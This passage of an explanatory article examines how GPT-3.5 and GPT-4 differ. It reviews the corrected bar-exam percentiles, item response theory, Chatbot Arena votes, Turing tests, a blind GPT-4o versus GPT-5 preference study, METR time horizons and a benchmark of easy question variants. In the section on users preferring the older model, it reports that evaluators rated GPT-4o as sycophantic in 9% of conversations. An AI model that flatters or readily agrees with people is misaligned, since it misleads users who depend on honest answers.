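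Using the higher figure is defensible, because most candidates see many practice questions in preparation courses and OpenAI gave GPT-4 worked examples on the other multiple-choice exams it reported. But even with the best prompt Martínez found, GPT-4 would have been well short of the top 10% of first-time takers.

The written score is much less secure. Martínez found three main faults in how Katz and colleagues marked it:

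- They had no official rubric. NCBE graders get detailed guidelines for each question, but Katz and colleagues used "representative good answers" from Maryland. Nobody outside the state's board knows what marks those answers received.
- The markers were lawyers without reported training in bar exam grading. Official graders practice on 30 sample essays until they agree on what each mark means.
- They knew at first that they were marking a model's work. They later showed samples to other people, whose assessments matched or exceeded theirs.

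None of this shows that the marks were too high. Katz and colleagues wrote that they had debated each mark and tried to be somewhat conservative. But Martínez's estimates for the written half are sensitive to small errors, because so many candidates score close to the average. He calculated that if GPT-4's written score were nine points lower, that half would drop from the 42nd percentile of first-time takers to the 24th. The whole exam would fall from the 62nd to about the 52nd.

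Martínez was also suspicious of the written score because GPT-4 had only tied with GPT-3.5 on three other exams that involve writing, but those ties are weak evidence about how well GPT-4 writes.

### The original authors' reply

Katz and Bommarito told Reuters in May 2023 that they stood by the 90th percentile. They considered it conservative because they had excluded GPT-4's high essay scores and had compared GPT-4 with candidates from before the Covid-19 pandemic, which they suspected had hurt law students' learning. They agreed with Martínez that the lack of published score distributions makes it difficult to convert any score to a percentile.

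Neither reason answers the main objection, that February candidates are mostly repeaters. Discarding high essay scores might make 297 a conservative score, but it doesn't make February candidates representative. The pandemic would have had to lower scores enormously to close the gap. With the same spread of scores, 298 would be at the 90th percentile of first-time takers only if their average were about 254, which is below the pass mark in every UBE state and 34 points below the average Martínez used.

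The version Katz and colleagues published in April 2024 still reports 297. They added that they couldn't replicate the NCBE's full grading process, and they listed Martínez's paper in their references.

According to *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*, when *Live Science* asked OpenAI about the correction, a spokesperson pointed to the line in the technical report which says that Casetext and Stanford's CodeX center ran the exam. That line does not explain where the percentile came from.

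### The pass and the gap between the models

GPT-4 still passed with a score of 298, which is 28 points above the most common pass mark and 25 above the highest, Arizona's. With the same multiple-choice score, it would have failed at a pass mark of 270 only if it had scored 112 or less on the written half instead of 140. On the proportional conversion, that is an average mark below 3.4 out of six, so the markers would have had to overscore its answers by more than 0.8 marks on average. Martínez agreed that only wildly inaccurate marking could have turned a fail into a pass.

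Martínez disputed GPT-4's percentile and the marking of its essays but accepted that it passed. Fast Company Middle East nevertheless ran the headline "Did OpenAI's GPT-4 really pass the bar exam?" The Live Science article's web address contains the words "it barely passed", though its current headline doesn't make that claim. The article assigns the 48th and 15th percentiles to first-time takers, but Martínez calculated them for people who passed. It also presents the effect of losing nine essay points as a fall in the overall result, though his figures were for the written half alone. Tech Brew (2024) was more careful, reporting both the lower percentiles and that the score was high enough to pass in every UBE state.

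In March 2026, Guinness World Records' *Highest AI score in the US Bar Exam* still credited GPT-4 with beating "90% of the humans that have taken the test".

The correction makes little difference to the comparison between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5's percentile was also too high. OpenAI's table lists it as "~10th", but its score of 213 is at about the 2nd percentile, both among first-time takers and on the February chart. GPT-4 therefore moves up from the 2nd percentile to the 62nd, instead of from the 10th to the 90th. The difference in points is still 85, or about two and a half standard deviations.

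The gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 would also remain large without the disputed essay marks. Nearly half of it, 41 points, comes from the multiple-choice part, which a program graded. On that part alone, GPT-3.5 scored at the 6th percentile of first-time takers and GPT-4 at the 79th.

The written answers also show how an important difference can be hard to see. On one question about expert witnesses, Katz and colleagues found that ChatGPT's answer was slightly longer than GPT-4's, but it left out one of the four requirements for admitting expert testimony and discussed an irrelevant rule. On a practical task about annulling a marriage, both models wrote long, reasonable-looking answers, but ChatGPT reached the wrong conclusion about which state's law applied. A reader without legal training could easily have thought the two models were about equally good. This fits OpenAI's remark about subtle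 differences in casual conversation, although these tasks were complex and noticing the difference took expertise.

### Later models

Later tests mostly used the multiple-choice part of the exam. In *Putting GPT-4o to the Sword* (2024), OpenAI's newer GPT-4o got 75.0% on the NCBE's sample questions, almost the same as GPT-4's 75.7% in the original study. This is poor evidence that GPT-4o was no better at law, because the two models answered different sets of questions and changing the prompt alone had shifted GPT-4's score by more than eight percentage points. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), a study of training Meta's Llama models on multiple-choice bar questions, repeats Martínez's corrected percentiles, but for qualified attorneys it gives the 45th rather than the 48th from Martínez's abstract.

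## 2024 to 2026: conversation as a test of capability

OpenAI said that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 can be hard to tell apart in casual conversation, but it offered no measurements of such conversation to support this. Since then, outside researchers have run blind votes between chatbots and Turing tests, in which a person chats with an unseen partner and decides whether it is a human or a machine. The results mostly support OpenAI's remark, but models that differ only slightly in conversation can still differ greatly in capability.

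### Why easy questions separate models poorly

Exam designers use item response theory to compare questions with test takers. In its simplest form, the chance of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

where a is the test taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty. When the two are equal, the chance is 50%. Suppose a weaker model has an ability of 0 and a stronger one has 1.5. These are invented numbers, not estimates for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

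| Difficulty (b) | Weaker model | Stronger model | Gap | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 (easy) | 98.2% | 99.6% | 1.4 points | about 450 |
| 0.75 (medium) | 32% | 68% | 36 points | about 14 |
| 6 (very hard) | 0.2% | 1.1% | 0.9 points | about 730 |

The last column shows roughly how many questions each model would have to answer before the gap between them was larger than chance would likely produce (twice its standard error). Fourteen medium questions are enough, but it takes 450 easy ones, and few people ask a chatbot that many and count the mistakes.

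The formula also has no threshold. The gap widens gradually as questions get harder, then narrows until it nearly vanishes on tasks that are too hard for both models. That narrowing fits the LeetCode results.

Real exams show a similar pattern. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested 38 models on a set of graduate economics problems. The share of correct answers ranged from 0.3% on the hardest problem to 98.7% on the easiest. Problems at either extreme barely distinguish the models, but scores on the whole set ranged from 27.4% for the weakest model to 83.4% for the strongest.

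Unlike questions on an easy exam, many remarks in casual conversation have no correct reply. Researchers therefore ask people which reply they prefer or whether the writer seems human, which isn't quite the same as asking which model is more capable.

### Votes between anonymous models

Chatbot Arena is a website where anyone can type a prompt and get answers from two anonymous models. The user votes for one answer, declares a tie or marks both as bad, and learns the models' names only afterwards. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) reported in *Chatbot Arena* that about 90,000 users had cast some 240,000 votes by January 2024.

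They turn the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which is the formula above with the opponent's rating in place of the question's difficulty. On the familiar chess scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, so a win rate of p corresponds to a lead of

400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

points. The 61.1% preference for GPT-4 over GPT-3.5 Turbo in OpenAI's launch test is therefore worth about 78 points, and the 70.2% over the older GPT-3.5 is worth about 149.

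In the Arena, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 beat that month's GPT-3.5 Turbo in 59% of 1,025 battles, a small lead of about 63 points. The margin of error is about three percentage points, so this agrees well with OpenAI's 61.1%. Allowing for uncertainty, Chiang and colleagues ranked this GPT-4 from 3rd to 7th and GPT-3.5 Turbo from 6th to 18th, so the ranges overlap. The size of the difference depended a lot on the version of GPT-4. The later GPT-4 Turbo beat the same GPT-3.5 Turbo 77% of the time, a lead of about 210 points.

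These votes still don't measure casual conversation. The average exchange lasted 1.3 turns, so people were mostly judging single answers. Chiang and colleagues expected the users to be mainly hobbyists and researchers, who probably ask harder questions than most people.

In a smaller experiment, Chiang and colleagues showed how much the topic matters. They had GPT-4 Turbo judge GPT-4's answers against those of Meta's Llama 2 70B on 30 user prompts from each of several topics.

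| Topic | GPT-4's win rate |
|---|---|
| Film recommendations | 53.3% |
| Travel itineraries | 58.3% |
| Wordplay and linguistic analysis | 58.3% |
| Basic Python programming | 65.0% |
| Poetry | 66.7% |
| SQL database queries | 73.3% |
| Multi-threading in C and C++ | 86.7% |
| Programming a game in Python | 96.7% |

This is close to the breakdown by topic that OpenAI's launch test lacked. Llama 2 is a reasonable stand-in for GPT-3.5, since GPT-4 beat it in 62% of their Arena battles. Each topic had only 30 prompts, so the order of neighboring rows means little, but chance can't plausibly explain the gap between 53% and 97%. GPT-4 Turbo may have favored answers that resembled its own, but that would have raised GPT-4's win rate on films as well as on programming, so it doesn't easily explain the difference between topics.

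Arena users also missed part of the difference between the models' answers. Chiang and colleagues asked graduate students, as experts, to rejudge 160 of the battles between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo without knowing which model was which, and to check facts with a search engine. The original users had preferred GPT-4 Turbo 76.3% of the time, while the two experts preferred it 82.5% and 89.4% of the time. In rating points, the lead grows from about 203 to 269 or 370. The experts also disagreed with each other, but Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the additional disagreement between users and experts to users making mistakes or overlooking factual errors.

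### Turing tests with both models

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, ran two Turing tests that included both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In each, a judge chatted by text with one partner for up to five minutes and then decided whether the partner was human. They also included ELIZA, a rules-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that judges wouldn't take just any chatbot for a human. The table gives the share of games in which the judge decided the partner was human.

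| Partner | 2023 test | 2024 test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 50% (855 games) | 54% |
| GPT-3.5 | 14% (28 games) | 50% |
| ELIZA | 22% | 22% |
| Humans | 66% | 67% |

The language models in the table received almost the same persona prompt in both years, with instructions to be young, casual and very concise, to use slang and to misspell words.

For the first test, described in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), Jones and Bergen recruited volunteers through social media. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 with every prompt they tried on both. However, the website gave more games to versions that were succeeding, so a version with an unlucky start had few chances to recover. The fairest comparison is probably on one prompt with which GPT-3.5 passed in 20% of 79 games and GPT-4 passed in 31% of 446.

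The second test was a better experiment. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, randomly assigned 500 paid participants to five groups, one of human partners and four of judges, and each participant played once. They had predicted that GPT-4 would beat GPT-3.5, but its lead of four percentage points was not statistically significant. With about 100 games per model, the result is compatible with anything from a 10-point lead for GPT-3.5 to an 18-point lead for GPT-4, so there may be a difference, but not a large one.

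GPT-3.5's jump from 14% to 50% is hard to explain. The second test used the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which may have been better at playing a character. Practice among the judges is a less likely reason, because GPT-3.5 passed only 16% of its 2023 games with first-time judges, though there were just 19 of those games.

The 2024 result is the best direct evidence for OpenAI's remark about casual conversation, since 36% of the judges made small talk and only 13% tested knowledge or reasoning. Of the reasons they gave for their verdicts, 43% were about linguistic style and 10% were about knowledge and reasoning. Judges who asked about logic or math were right 78% of the time, although they may have been better judges to begin with.

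But the experiment also deliberately hid differences in capability. The persona prompt told both models not to be too knowledgeable, especially about math and languages, so greater knowledge gave a model no advantage.

A later experiment shows how much depends on the persona a model is given. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had judges talk to a person and an AI system at the same time and pick the human. They did not test GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person in 73% of games when its prompt gave it the persona of a shy young person who uses internet slang, but in only 36% when the prompt just told it to convince the judge it was human.

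GPT-4o, which had only the minimal prompt, won 21% of the time, compared with 23% for ELIZA. If the win rate measured capability, GPT-4o would be about level with ELIZA, a program from the 1960s that can't do any of the tasks on OpenAI's exams. The win rate instead measured how human the systems seemed to the judges.

### When users preferred the older model

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed the older models from ChatGPT's menu. Many users objected that GPT-4o had been warmer and more engaging and that GPT-5 was stiff and robotic. Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations, tested this complaint with 490 paid evaluators and 850 conversations. The evaluators chose personal topics, such as venting, sensitive life advice and casual chat, and did not know which model was which.

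They preferred GPT-4o in 48% of the conversations and GPT-5 in 43%, with 9% ties. Surge AI called this a clear preference, but the margin of error on the five-point difference is about six points, so the difference could be due to chance. The test did show that GPT-5 had no large advantage over its predecessor in personal conversation.

It also shows that evaluators could notice differences without agreeing on which model was better. They marked GPT-4o as sycophantic (too quick to flatter or agree) in 9% of cases and GPT-5 in 2%. One evaluator thought GPT-4o had understood the vulnerability behind a message, while GPT-5 gave useful advice but missed the emotion. Another, who wanted practical dating advice, found GPT-4o's reassurance excessive. These are differences in manner, and a more capable model can have either one.

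*From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (Afridi, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) describes GPT-5 as a system made up of a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chooses between them, partly based on the conversation's expected complexity. Someone who only makes small talk with GPT-5 may therefore never reach the reasoning model.

### Grading tasks by human time

To measure the gap between two models, researchers need tasks hard enough to separate them and a scale with no upper limit. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, grades tasks by how long they take skilled people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as how long people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works.

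METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can.
2. It averages the times of those who succeed.
3. It runs each model on each task six times.
4. It fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

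The curve has the same shape as the item response formula, with the logarithm of human time standing in for difficulty.

METR originally estimated a horizon of 36 seconds for an early GPT-3.5 model and about five minutes for GPT-4. People usually take a few seconds to reply in casual conversation, so most chat would be easy for both models if these horizons applied to it. This comparison is only suggestive, because the tasks are mostly software work and METR expects horizons to vary greatly between fields. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, more than 25 times GPT-4's.

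The exact time horizons are less certain than they appear. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that 2-minute tasks are almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. GPT-4's horizon falls in that range, where a slight improvement in ability can lengthen the horizon considerably. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is much more reliable than any single estimate.

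Kwa and colleagues found in 2025 that the time horizons of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR updated its measurements in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added tasks that take people far longer, and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. METR also added tasks that require judgment, on which models were weaker than on coding. When its staff asked models to design new AI evaluations, they found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, who had criticized the use of professional exams in 2023, welcomed the more creative tests, which partly meet his and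 Narayanan's call for tests on real professional work.

### Easy questions that still reveal faults

Easy questions can still separate models if the scoring measures how often a model answers a whole series correctly. In the invented example above, the two models got 98.2% and 99.6% of easy questions right. Their chances of answering 20 of them without a mistake are about 70% and 92%, so the gap grows from 1.4 percentage points to about 23.

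Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues built a benchmark around this idea in *Humanity's First Exam* (2026). It has 544 questions that most people can answer, arranged in groups of four close variants. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. They averaged 85.8% when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and the variants in a group.

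The choice of scoring method makes an even bigger difference across a wider range of models. Kelly and colleagues scored 12 representative models on the same questions in two ways. When a model only had to get a group right once, scores ran from 98.5% to 100%. When it had to be right every time, they ran from 18.6% to 92.4%.

Small changes in wording also affect results on older benchmarks. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reworded questions from the grade-school math benchmark GSM8K. The typical model got 93.8% of the original questions right, but got 18% of those wrong in at least one rewording. Someone who asks each question once, as people do in conversation, would not see this inconsistency.

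Humanity's First Exam, however, overrepresents easy questions that models get wrong. Kelly and colleagues started from failures that people had shared on social media, and kept a new question only if at least one of five recent models got it wrong at least once in four tries, so models probably make fewer mistakes in ordinary chat. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so a text-only conversation would miss most of the faults that the benchmark found.
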